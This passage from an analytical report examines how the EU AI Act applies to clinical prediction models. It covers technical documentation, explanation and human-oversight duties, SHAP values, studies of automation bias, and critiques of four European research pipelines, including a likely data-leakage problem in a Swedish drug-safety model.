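EN 18286, the standard for this record, was still a draft when the law firm CMS explained in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that it turned Article 17 into concrete controls that a company can implement and audit. A provider that meets the mandatory clauses gains the presumption of conformity for the requirements they cover, but only once the standard has been adopted and cited in the Official Journal. The last of these steps was completed in October 2026, when the Commission cited the standard.

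### The simplified form for smaller companies

The original Act let small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) provide the Annex IV information in a simplified manner. The Omnibus extended this to small mid-caps. An SME has fewer than 250 employees and a small mid-cap fewer than 750, and both must also stay within financial limits. The Commission has to create a form for these companies, and notified bodies must accept it.

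The Omnibus sets no deadline for the form, and the Commission had apparently not issued it by early December 2026. A company that wants to simplify its documentation must use the form, so smaller companies have to plan for the full version of Annex IV until the form exists.

Even then, the benefit may be modest for medical devices. The form will simplify how a company presents the elements of Annex IV, but the company must still cover all of them, provide everything the MDR requires, and run the same tests, which take most of the work.

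A hospital spin-off may not qualify as an SME, however small it is. Under the EU definition, a company is generally not an SME if public bodies control 25% or more of it, though there are exceptions, for instance for universities. The drug-reaction company might therefore not qualify if a public hospital kept a 30% share in it.

A separate rule lets SMEs simplify parts of their quality management system, unless they have partner or linked enterprises. The Omnibus extended this rule from the smallest companies to all SMEs, but not to small mid-caps. The Commission still has to develop guidelines on which parts companies may simplify. For other organisations, Article 17(2) makes the effort proportionate to their size, provided that this does not weaken protection.

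### Diligence and safety

A provider can diligently complete all this documentation and still sell an unsafe model. Imanov and colleagues call documentation that nobody verifies or updates "transparency theater". They say TeMLM addresses this problem by tying each statement to a recorded event and measuring properties such as leakage.

Their own paper illustrates how hard this is. It reports the same four leakage rates in two tables but defines them differently. In one table they are the share of training notes with a near-duplicate in the other sets, and in the other they are the share of test notes above a similarity threshold. The training set is almost five times as large as the test set, so the two shares are unlikely to match. A completeness score would miss this because it only checks that a field has a value.

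Documentation also fails if nobody reads it. Many of the MIMIC studies that Ramadan and colleagues reviewed used diagnosis codes assigned after discharge, despite the warning in the database's documentation.

The same review supports the usual argument for documentation, which is that outsiders cannot find faults without it. Ramadan and colleagues could identify these studies only because the inputs were listed in the articles, not just described as "data from the health record". Johnson and colleagues had trouble rebuilding published data sets because selection rules were missing.

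A hospital can find some faults without documents, so the reply goes too far if it means that every fault requires them. The hospital can discover that a model's predicted risks are too high by running it silently on its own patients. It needs documentation to find out why, and to notice errors that affect the test as well as the model. For example, if the outcome labels are biased, the hospital's own test can look fine, and the hospital would find the weakness only by reading how the team defined the outcome.

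Neither Kalokyri and colleagues nor Imanov and colleagues tested whether better documentation helps reviewers find more faults. Researchers could test this fairly simply by planting known errors in several pipelines, giving some reviewers a full technical file and others a short summary, and counting the errors each group finds.

In the meantime, a notified body should check the claims in the file. It could rerun the final test, compare the number of patients left after each exclusion with the stored data, and trace a few alerts from the log back to the model version that produced them. If those checks fail, it should place little trust in the rest of the file, however complete it is.

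## Explanations and human oversight

A pharmacist who gets an alert from the drug-reaction model sees a predicted risk and perhaps the inputs that raised it. The pharmacist uses this information to decide whether to act, without first reading the technical documentation. The Act relies on people in this position to notice some of the model's mistakes, and many developers assume that they need an explanation of each prediction to do so.

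### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, note that researchers often mix these terms up. The distinctions they draw are roughly these:

- Transparency is the degree to which people receive appropriate information about a system, such as its purpose, development, performance and logic.
- Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how the model itself turns inputs into an output. A short decision tree is interpretable, but a large neural network is not.
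- Explainability usually refers to methods that make the predictions of an opaque model understandable. Most of these methods work post hoc, which means that a second program analyses the finished model.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, define an explanation more broadly, as an answer to a question that helps its audience understand something. The instructions for use can answer general questions, such as how many reactions the model misses, but they are the same for every patient, so they cannot show why one patient's risk is high.

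Article 13 of the Act uses "interpret" in yet another sense, requiring that deployers can interpret the model's output rather than the model itself. To interpret a predicted risk of 18%, a pharmacist has to know which outcome and period it refers to, but does not need to know how the model works.

### What Articles 13 and 14 require on a ward

Under Article 13(1), a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 of the European Commission's consolidated text requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the hospital to carry out.

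For the drug-reaction model, the two articles lead to a handful of questions that staff must be able to answer.

| Question | Legal basis | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What does 18% mean? | 13(1), 14(4)(c) | The outcome and time window, next to the number |
| Did the model use the right data? | 14(4)(a), on anomalies | The main inputs with their times, and a mark on missing ones |
| Is the model weak for patients like this one? | 14(4)(a), on limitations | Test results by patient group |
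| Can I ignore the alert? | 14(4)(d) | A way to dismiss it, and a hospital policy that permits this |
| How do we stop the system? | 14(4)(e) | A switch that turns off the alerts, and an older rule to return to |
| Why is this patient's risk high? | 13(3)(b)(iv), "where applicable" | A readable model or a post hoc explanation |

Only the last question needs an explanation of the individual prediction, and it has the weakest legal basis.

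### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions about them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Recital 171, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the output.

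Most clinical prediction models are high-risk because they are medical devices under Annex I. Article 86 covers them only if Annex III also lists their use. Patients therefore have no right under this article to an explanation of a decision based on the drug-reaction model.

Emergency triage is different because Annex III lists it. A patient who waited for hours after a model ranked the case as minor would have a plausible claim to an explanation under Article 86. MDCG's view that only Annex I should apply to triage devices creates some doubt, but Article 86 depends on whether Annex III lists a system and does not mention the conformity procedure. The hospital could also argue that a nurse made the decision independently and did not rely mainly on the model.

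Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR has its own rules for decisions that software makes without human involvement. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (*Dun & Bradstreet*) to show that these rules require some form of explanation. When the drug-reaction model raises an alert, a pharmacist decides what to do, so the GDPR rules probably do not apply. It is less clear whether they apply to patients without an alert, because nobody decides against reviewing them. For the rules to apply, a court would still have to find that missing a review affects a patient significantly enough.

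### Does the Act require explainable models?

*Complying with the EU AI Act* (2025), a paper on recognising hand gestures, presents explainability and interpretability as essential parts of the Act's transparency requirement. The argument behind this common claim has three premises:

1. Deployers must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately (Article 13(1)).
2. The people who oversee the system must be able to detect anomalies and decide when to disregard the output (Article 14(4)).
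3. Nobody can do this with an opaque model unless they get explanations of its predictions.

If all three hold, a provider must either use an interpretable model or add an explanation method. Sovrano and colleagues accept this conclusion because they think EU rules implicitly require explanation methods for opaque models. Recital 27, which is non-binding, gives them some support because it describes transparency as including "appropriate traceability and explainability".

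In *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (2023), Cecilia Panigutti and others argue that the Act neither requires explanation methods nor bans black-box models. Abgrall and colleagues likewise describe the Act as ensuring that users receive relevant documentation and information without requiring explanation tools.

The 2023 paper analysed the proposal, and the final Article 13 adds a passage on explaining output. However, that passage only requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to provide such information "where applicable". Article 14(4)(c) mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" as an example of what to take into account. The wording of both passages makes it unlikely that the legislature meant to make such tools compulsory.

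The reading that requires only adequate information therefore fits the text better, but it does not make compliance easy. A provider with an opaque model still has to show that ward staff can interpret the output and notice when something is wrong, and a long manual may not enable them to do so. Almada (2023), in *Governing the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that disclosing how a system was developed and used makes explanations harder to manipulate. On that view, trustworthy explanations require documentation, but documentation cannot replace them.

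The third premise is a claim about people, so experiments can test it. It helps to first know what the most popular kind of explanation contains.

### How to calculate SHAP values

SHAP is one of the most widely used post hoc methods. It divides a prediction among the inputs, using a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the gains of a game among its players. Suppose a very small version of the drug-reaction model uses only two inputs and predicts these risks:

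| | Good kidney function | Poor kidney function |
|---|---|---|
| No blood thinner | 2% | 4% |
| Blood thinner | 5% | 18% |

A patient on a blood thinner with poor kidney function has a predicted risk of 18%. SHAP compares this prediction with the average prediction in a reference group. In this group, half the patients take a blood thinner, and 20% have poor kidney function, whether or not they take a blood thinner.

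1. With neither input fixed, the average prediction is 5%.
2. If every patient in the group took a blood thinner and their kidney function stayed as it is, the average would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 18% = 7.6%.
3. If every patient had poor kidney function and their use of blood thinners stayed as it is, the average would be 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 18% = 11%.
4. With both inputs fixed, the prediction is 18%.

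The effect of an input depends on whether the other one is already fixed, so SHAP averages the two cases:

blood thinner: ½ × [(7.6 − 5) + (18 − 11)] = 4.8 percentage points

kidney function: ½ × [(11 − 5) + (18 − 7.6)] = 8.2 percentage points

The average prediction and the two values add up to the patient's predicted risk (5 + 4.8 + 8.2 = 18). With more inputs, the method averages over every order in which they could be fixed. Thirty inputs have more than a billion combinations, so software usually approximates the values or exploits the model's structure.

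### What SHAP values leave out

These SHAP values do not show what would happen if one input changed, because SHAP splits the large joint effect of the two inputs between them and compares the patient with an average. According to the table of risks, the predicted risk would fall by 14 points without the blood thinner (from 18% to 4%) and by 13 points with good kidney function (from 18% to 5%). A pharmacist might wrongly conclude from the SHAP values that kidney function matters more for this patient, and that stopping the blood thinner would lower the predicted risk by 4.8 points.

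The values also depend on the reference group, even when the model and the patient stay the same. If everyone in that group took a blood thinner, the blood thinner's value would be zero and kidney function would get 10.4 points.

Even the 14-point fall is only a change in the prediction. The model learned which patients tend to have reactions, and some of the difference may come from the illnesses for which doctors prescribe blood thinners. Stopping the drug could also cause a stroke, which the model does not predict. A SHAP value therefore does not establish what caused a reaction or which treatment is right.

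A SHAP explanation does not show that the prediction is correct. The SHAP values always add up to the model's output, even when that output is far off. If the laboratory had sent creatinine in the wrong unit, SHAP would still attribute 8.2 points to poor kidney function. Seeing this could help a pharmacist who knows that the patient's kidneys are healthy, but displaying the creatinine value would help just as much.

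Günther and colleagues show that larger models cause further problems. In their example, a doctor uses a model of heart disease and sees a SHAP value of −0.22 for the age of a 43-year-old patient. In a plot of many patients, the SHAP values for age rise with age, which suggests that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. But for one patient in their data, the predicted risk falls with age even though the plot rises. This happens because changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, which the plot for age does not show.

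Günther and colleagues propose "explanation cards" to accompany SHAP values. For 50 similar patients, the software varies one input at a time and draws the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction. If the two are far apart, the card includes a warning to the doctor not to read the plot as the effect of an input such as age. The idea is promising, but they leave it to future studies to test whether the cards prevent misunderstandings.

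Sovrano and colleagues are more favourable to SHAP. They rated ten explanation methods and combined the ratings into scores for different parts of the Act. SHAP came first overall for Articles 13 and 14, with 0.84 out of 1. The ratings are judgements based on the literature. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers later changed all of them. They rated the stability of SHAP at 4 out of 5, whereas Günther and colleagues show that its values can vary widely between similar patients if the model is complex. The comparison also left out models that people can interpret directly, so it gives no reason to prefer an opaque model with SHAP to a simple one.

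### Models simple enough to read

The four risks in the table explain the two-input model better than the SHAP values do. They show that the combination of inputs is dangerous and what the model would predict if either input were different.

Larger models can be readable too. In a logistic regression without interaction terms, each input adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the event, whatever the other inputs are. An additive model is more flexible because it gives each input its own curve, so the effect of age can rise slowly until 70 and steeply after that. Günther and colleagues point out that SHAP values are reliable in exactly this case, because each value then depends only on its own input. Staff could get the same information by reading the curves directly.

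Even types of model that are usually readable have limits. Few people can follow a regression with 100 coefficients, and a coefficient does not show that a variable causes the outcome. An additive model without interaction terms could also miss part of the danger of giving a blood thinner to a patient with poor kidney function.

Abgrall and colleagues report that opaque models often predict only minimally better than readable ones on structured medical data, and the review of delirium models mentioned earlier found no consistent advantage for complex algorithms. Because better prediction is the usual argument for opaque models, a team should build a readable model first and measure how much a complex one adds. If the complex model detected 83% of reactions and the readable one 82% with the same number of alerts, there would be little reason to choose the complex one, but a difference of ten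 percentage points would be a strong reason to choose it.

Abgrall and colleagues also present the case against requiring explanations. Doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it works, and they cannot always explain their own decisions. The comparison with drugs is fair only if the evidence is similar, and most prediction models, unlike paracetamol, have not been through trials in patients.

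Explanations are more clearly useful during development. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model for predicting death in intensive care in which a priest's visit was a strong predictor. A developer who sees this can remove the input before the model is used on a ward. Developers also have time to repeat such checks on thousands of patients, whereas a pharmacist has only a few minutes for a single patient.

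### Do explanations help clinicians notice errors?

Automation bias is the Act's term for the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. A randomised trial by Sarah Jabbour and others (2023) tested whether explanations reduce it. In the trial, 457 hospital clinicians in the United States diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. They then saw predictions from an ordinary model and from one that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that influenced the prediction.

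| | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the explanations improved accuracy by about two points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations may still help somewhat, but even a gain at the upper end of that interval would not make up for the harm from the biased model. The trial used image explanations and written cases, so it is only indirect evidence about SHAP values used on a ward.

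In another experiment, reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues measured how much 27 radiologists relied on wrong suggestions. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
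|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions. The suggestions were simulated and were wrong far more often than a hospital would accept, so the figures do not predict error rates in practice.

Studies of other kinds of decision support suggest a similar pattern. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the system suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it did not. Part of this gap could arise because the system made its mistakes on harder cases. The paper also describes clinicians as "significantly more confident" with the system switched on, but the p-value of 0.058 is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

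The data clinicians give a model can matter as much as their judgement. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* reports an experiment in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The accuracy of their biopsy recommendations hardly changed with AI support (69.8% before, 69.2% after). The model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on who did the scan.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* provides some evidence to the contrary. In the study, people without medical training read radiology reports. When both they and the AI were wrong at first, they moved towards the right answer after seeing the explanation for the wrong prediction, apparently because it made them think again. A pharmacist with 38 alerts a week may have less time to do that. Abgrall and colleagues also warn that explanations can overload clinicians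 or make them too confident in a model.

The argument for mandatory explanations assumes that they help clinicians detect a model's errors, and these results weaken that assumption. Article 14 expects clinicians to be able to detect such errors, but Jabbour's trial found no clear sign that explanations gave them this ability. Adding SHAP values to the screen therefore does not show that a provider's system meets Article 14.

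### What effective oversight needs

Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise this as too narrow. They fear that providers will only add a warning to the system, and argue that the duty should require measures that reduce the bias. They also point out that the provider controls the interface, but the hospital controls many other causes of the bias, such as workload and the working environment. Article 26(2) partly fills this gap by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

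The first requirement is time. At 20 minutes per review, 38 alerts take almost 13 hours of a pharmacist's week. If the hospital provides only six hours, each alert gets less than ten minutes. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports concern that people rely too heavily on opaque systems when under time pressure or a heavy workload.

Pharmacists also need the authority to disagree with the model. A hospital weakens that authority if staff must write a justification for every alert they dismiss but not for those they accept, because agreeing becomes easier. Letting staff record a reason with one click in both cases would be fairer. The authority must also cover patients without an alert, because a pharmacist who sees only alerts cannot catch the patients the model missed. Nurses and doctors therefore need a way to request a review whatever the patient's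 score.

The alert rate has to stay low enough for people to consider each alert. Most alerts are false, so staff will rightly dismiss some of them, but careless dismissals can make the system worse. Suppose pharmacists dismiss 30% of the 1,900 alerts in the test without looking closely, choosing no better than chance. They would dismiss about 125 of the 415 alerts that precede a reaction, and the share of reactions that lead to a review would fall from 83% to 58%, below the 70% that the hospital's old rule found.

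The hospital can check for this by following up patients whose alerts were dismissed. If pharmacists dismiss alerts at random, about 22% of these patients will have a reaction, the same share as among all alerts in the test. If pharmacists' judgement helps them choose which alerts to dismiss, the share will be much lower. This comparison is less biased than most, because these patients did not get the review that might have prevented a reaction.

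Staff also need the results, because a pharmacist who never learns what happened to the patients cannot tell which alerts were right to dismiss. A monthly list of reactions after dismissed alerts, and of reactions without any alert, would show where staff and the model each go wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier warn against overcorrection, in which people distrust the output so much that the system loses its value. Feedback should therefore include the alerts that led to a useful change in treatment.

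A provider can test much of this before launch. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, and counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. The drug-reaction team could use this method with pharmacists on 40 old cases, with errors planted in ten of them. It could also test whether anyone reads the explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the explanations for ten insulin doses without telling the clinicians. If pharmacists are as confident in alerts with nonsensical explanations as in those with real ones, the explanations are not helping them oversee the model.

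## How published pipelines measure up to the objectives

Several European research teams have tried to build trustworthy clinical AI, or to guide others in doing so, with reference to the EU's rules. The teams behind the four projects examined here focused their testing on how well models rank patients, and hardly tested fairness, human oversight or performance at other hospitals.

### A drug-safety pipeline from Kalmar

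The project closest to the invented drug-reaction model comes from Kalmar County, Sweden. In *Evaluation of the impact of expert knowledge*, Björneld, Hammar and colleagues (2025) draw on their own experience and two publications to list five objectives for a machine-learning pipeline. They cite the Act to explain why trustworthiness matters.

| Objective | Their definition | What their evaluation tested |
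|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | High-quality models with consistent and reliable performance | Mainly the AUC |
| High generalisability | Good performance on new data | Only held-out data from the same project |
| Efficiency | As little manual work as possible | Nothing, since they did not measure working hours |
| Scalability | The ability to handle growing data volumes and processing demands | Run times on one project's data |
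| Trustworthiness | Models that comply with fairness, transparency and responsible development | Nothing directly |

The data cover ten years of diagnoses and medication. The models predict ventricular arrhythmia, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Some drugs can cause it by prolonging the QT interval, a phase of the heartbeat measured on an electrocardiogram.

The team's method, called aKDFE, prepares the data in two steps:

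1. Software combines recorded events into new variables, such as the number of days between a diagnosis and a later prescription. After each stage, it keeps roughly the 200 variables that are available for the most patients.
2. It converts the many rows per patient into a single row, by counting how often each event occurs and adding up the recorded values.

A second program then fills gaps, selects 5, 10 or 15 variables and trains several types of model. The team ran everything with and without information from Janusmed Risk Profile, a Swedish database in which experts score drugs by their risk of prolonging the QT interval. These were the best results:

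| Data | AUC without Janusmed | AUC with Janusmed |
|---|---|---|
| Original events | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| After step 1 | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| After step 2 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Björneld and colleagues conclude that the patient-level format greatly improves prediction, and that neither step 1 alone nor the Janusmed scores made a significant difference. However, their statistical test compares AUCs from different model settings on the same data. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the improvement does not depend on the settings, but not that it would hold for other patients.

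### Why the AUC of 0.998 is doubtful

Björneld and colleagues acknowledge that such high values raise concerns about leakage. The three inputs most strongly correlated with the outcome were diagnosis codes for arrhythmia, including I49.9. The researchers consider this clinically plausible because patients with earlier heart problems are at higher risk.

A companion study makes that explanation hard to accept. Nordqvist, Björneld and colleagues (2026), in *Drug-Induced QT Prolongation*, followed 188,453 people from the same county for a year. Ventricular arrhythmia was recorded in 477 of them, and I49.9 is one of the codes that define this outcome. Only 113 of the 477 had an earlier diagnosis, as did 581 people without the outcome. For a single yes-or-no input, the AUC is:

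AUC = (1 + sensitivity − false positive rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.237 − 0.003) / 2 ≈ 0.62

An earlier diagnosis is therefore a strong warning sign for the few people who have one, but it cannot by itself explain an AUC of 0.998. Even if a model ranked those 113 people perfectly, it would need an AUC of about 0.997 for the other 364 to reach 0.998 overall. This comparison does not prove leakage, because the two studies may differ in which patients they include and how far back they look. But the simplest explanation is that some of the diagnosis codes used as inputs were the outcome itself. Björneld and colleagues do not explain how the pipeline kept the outcome codes out of the inputs.

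The results after step 1 have a different problem, which is leakage. The best model without Janusmed reached an AUC of 0.917 using only sex, age at the event, the date of the event, and the date on which the patient died or left the study, with no information about drugs or diagnoses. The last of these inputs is leakage because a live system cannot know when a patient will die. The model also classified each row by finding the most similar rows in the training data. The paper describes no rule for keeping all of a patient's rows in the same set, so the model may have recognised patients by their age, sex and date of death.

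The time of prediction is also unrealistic. In the companion study, follow-up began on the day a person first reached their highest Janusmed risk level in the ten-year period. On that day, nobody could have known whether the level would rise further. This is acceptable in a study of associations, but a prediction model needs a starting point that software can recognise when it occurs.

The outcome label is weak as well. Of the 477 people with ventricular arrhythmia, 161 (34%) were taking drugs with no known increased risk according to Janusmed. Nordqvist and colleagues point out that they cannot tell from their data whether a drug caused the event. A model trained on this outcome therefore predicts arrhythmia in general rather than adverse drug events specifically.

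These problems also limit what can be concluded from the Janusmed result. A model with an AUC of 0.998 has almost no room to improve, so the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit from the risk scores. The companion study suggests that the scores contain some information. After adjustment for age, sex, earlier diagnoses and other factors, the odds of arrhythmia were 2.1 times as high for people at the highest risk level as for those at the lowest (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 2.9).

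The paper also reports Brier scores, which normally reflect calibration. For all but one type of model, however, they equal the share of wrong classifications, apart from rounding. This happens when the formula is applied to yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities, so these scores provide no evidence of calibration.

The team could resolve most of the doubt with two reruns. One would use only information recorded before a realistic time of prediction, and the other would test the model only on patients without an earlier arrhythmia.

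### The Valencia framework

*A Development Framework for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Health* (de-Manuel-Vicente, Fernández-Narro and colleagues, 2024), from the Universitat Politècnica de València, provides guidance and example code that developers can adapt, rather than a single model. It includes a matrix that organizes technical methods by the EU's ethical requirements and the stages of a system's life, and a checklist of 37 items.

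The framework covers four of the seven requirements: privacy and data governance, fairness, transparency, and technical robustness. It leaves human oversight, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability to future work. The discussion nevertheless describes the methods as addressing all the EU's requirements. The checklist includes protection against attacks on the model, but the paper lists methods for this as possible additions.

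The researchers tried the code on two public data sets, one with 101,768 hospital stays of patients with diabetes in the United States between 1999 and 2008, and the other with 1,190 records on heart disease from 1988. The paper mostly shows example plots, such as a calibration curve and a comparison of three ways to handle data with fewer women than men. These plots show that the code runs on two different tables, but not that a developer who uses it ends up with a better model. Both data sets are also old and lack acquisition dates, which makes them a poor test of the advice on monitoring changes over time.

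Some of the methods need a clinician's judgement. The code uses the 95th percentile to handle extreme values of single variables. If this rule were applied to creatinine without review, it could alter the values of the patients with the worst kidney function, who are the most important ones for a drug-reaction model to identify. The framework also recommends imputation for every kind of missing value, although standard imputation methods assume values are missing at random.

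In a later version, de-Manuel-Vicente, Fernández-Narro and Blanes-Selva call the framework TAIDEV and provide four code pipelines for the same two data sets. The same laboratory also led work on 14 design requirements for clinical AI software, according to ITACA's *BDSLab researchers lead an international study to minimise the risks*.

### ALTAI in the AI-PROGNOSIS project

The EU-funded project AI-PROGNOSIS uses clinical records and data from wearable devices to develop models that predict the risk and progression of Parkinson's disease and patients' response to medication. *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be* (Saad, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project applied ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list, at each stage of development.

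Ten of the project's developers and data scientists rated the importance of 19 topics from the list (17 according to the abstract) as low, medium or high. Their average ratings were then converted to scores out of 10.

| Average score | Topics |
|---|---|
| 7.1 to 8.4 | Accuracy, privacy, reliability, fallback plans, human agency, explainability, communication, auditability |
| 6.0 to 6.8 | Bias, stakeholder participation, data governance, human oversight, resistance to attacks |
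| 5.0 to 5.8 | Accessibility, risk management, general safety, traceability |
| 4.7 to 4.8 | Effects on work and skills, effects on society |
| 0 | Environmental well-being, which the participants considered unrelated to the project |

Saad and colleagues emphasise the low scores for effects on society, but for a provider under the Act, the scores for risk management and traceability are more worrying. These scores correspond to about 1.5 to 1.7 on the original scale of 1 to 3, between low and medium, yet Articles 9 and 12 require risk management and logging for high-risk systems. A team that allocated its time according to these ratings would neglect work that a notified body has to check.

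The survey is small, and Saad and colleagues do not claim that it represents other projects. They also note that they did not ask patients, carers or clinicians. The results are harder to interpret because the average scores leave out anyone who considered a topic irrelevant. A topic that nine people called irrelevant and one rated high would score 10.

More fundamentally, the survey measured what developers consider important, not whether the system meets any requirement. The paper describes many sensible measures, including stress tests with manipulated inputs, design sessions with patients and clinicians, software that tracks model versions, and an internal ethics board. It reports no stress test results or model performance figures. It provides evidence that a project can organise its work around ALTAI, but not that doing so made the models more trustworthy.

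The paper also cites Article 29 of the Act in connection with human oversight. That article set out deployers' duties in the 2021 proposal, but they are now in Article 26.

### A heart-failure model with a cost analysis

*Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)* (Yu, Dippel and colleagues, 2025) is the most conventional of the four projects and has the most credible performance figures. It used the records of 30,021 patients in the Swedish region of Västra Götaland who left hospital after a first diagnosis of heart failure. The model estimates each patient's risk of dying within a year and is meant to help doctors decide whether home care would suit them better than further hospital stays.

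The chosen model, which combines many small decision trees, had an AUC of 0.804 (95% confidence interval 0.792 to 0.816). Its Brier score was 0.135, compared with about 0.170 for giving every patient the average risk of 22%. The calibration curves were also good. All the patients came from one region, and the paper's main text has no results for separate patient groups.

The team then assigned weights to the consequences of each decision. These "costs" are not amounts of money but numbers between −1 and 1 that the project's clinicians agreed on as an example, with lower numbers being better. Adding the weights for treatment and for errors gives these totals for quality of life:

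| | Home care | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Patient dies within a year | −1 | 1 |
| Patient survives the year | −0.5 | 0 |

Home care has the better total in both rows, and also under the weights for the healthcare system. Taken literally, the weights imply that every patient should get home care, which would make the model unnecessary. The team chose the 25% decision threshold to maximise the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, rather than deriving it from these weights. Writing the weights down is still useful because it exposes this kind of inconsistency before anyone uses the model.

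Yu and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4.1, to explain the predictions and suggest what to do. A clinician from the development team rated the texts for ten artificial patients on a scale from 1 to 5. Explanations of how certain the prediction was averaged 4.2 for accuracy, but advice on reducing future risks averaged only 1.7, and the clinician found it unrealistic and often unfounded. Two outside clinicians were more positive overall. Current language models are much stronger than GPT-4.1 and might give better advice, but a provider would have to test that.

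The paper states that the cost analysis aligns with the Act because it separates risks to patients from risks to the healthcare system. This is only partly convincing. Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a hospital's expenses belong in that assessment only if they affect patients. The analysis also does not cover the other parts of Article 9, such as foreseeable misuse and measures to reduce each risk.

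### The four projects compared

| Objective | How the projects tested it | What the tests showed | What the papers only assert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good discrimination | Kalmar and heart failure: AUC on held-out data | 0.804 for heart failure; Kalmar's 0.998 is doubtful | Valencia: the methods make models robust |
| Good calibration | Heart failure: curves and Brier score; Valencia: an example curve | Good calibration for heart failure in one region | Nothing specific |
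| No leakage | Kalmar: correlations between inputs and outcome | Strong signs of leakage | Kalmar: the codes reflect earlier illness |
| Good performance elsewhere and later | No test of a finished model in another region or period | Nothing | Kalmar: the method has high potential to generalise |
| Little bias between groups | Valencia: three ways to handle an imbalance between the sexes | Example plots from old data | AI-PROGNOSIS: reviews of the inputs reduce hidden bias |
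| Reproducibility | Valencia: public code and data | Others can try to rerun the examples | AI-PROGNOSIS: version tracking supports it |
| Useful explanations | Heart failure: ratings by three clinicians | Good explanations, poor advice | AI-PROGNOSIS: the explanations suit their users |
| Effective human oversight | No test of whether users notice errors | Nothing | AI-PROGNOSIS: the design supports oversight |
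| Risk management | No test | Nothing | Heart failure: the cost analysis aligns with the Act |
| Scalability | Kalmar: run times | Some models were too slow for the event data | Kalmar: automation makes larger projects easier |

A model with an empty result for an objective might still meet it, since research papers usually answer a narrow question and none of these teams was applying for a certificate. But a company that wanted to turn one of the models into a product could not use the paper as evidence for most of what Articles 8 to 15 require.

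### Where the objectives conflict

The Kalmar project shows how scalability can conflict with expert review, which requires the kind of manual work that automation is meant to avoid. Step 2 produced 1,411 variables in the version without Janusmed. If a pharmacist spent two minutes on each, the review would take about 47 hours, and the team would have to repeat it whenever the software generated new variables.

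However, each final model used at most 15 variables. A pharmacist could review those in half an hour and would probably have questioned the arrhythmia codes. The team can therefore let software generate the variables and have an expert check the ones it selects. The expert would not see useful variables that the software discarded. For example, software that keeps only the variables recorded for the most patients could drop a rare drug that is dangerous to the few people who take it.

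Computing time is another limit. On the original event data, one type of model did not finish, and another took 19.4 hours on average, compared with about two minutes for logistic regression. A neural network that processes events in order took 72 hours and did no better than chance. The team could train more types of model on the patient-level format, so it probably scales better, but it loses much of the order of events.

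The AutoPrognosis toolkit automatically selects methods and settings for filling in missing values, processing variables and training models. EHR-ML automates much of the work of preparing health records and building and testing a model. Neither toolkit can determine whether a diagnosis code was available at the time of prediction, or how many needless alerts ward staff can tolerate.

A common technique for rare events sets sensitivity against calibration. Both the Kalmar pipeline and the Valencia framework can balance the training data by adding artificial patients who have the event. Suppose the drug-reaction team did this until half of its training patients had a reaction, instead of 5%. The odds of a reaction would rise 19-fold, and a patient with a true risk of 10% would get a predicted risk of about 68%:

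odds = 19 × 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 2.11

predicted risk = 2.11 / (1 + 2.11) ≈ 68%

The team could correct this afterwards by recalibrating the model on data with the real event rate. Lowering the alert threshold would usually be simpler, because it also detects more of the reactions without changing the predicted risks.

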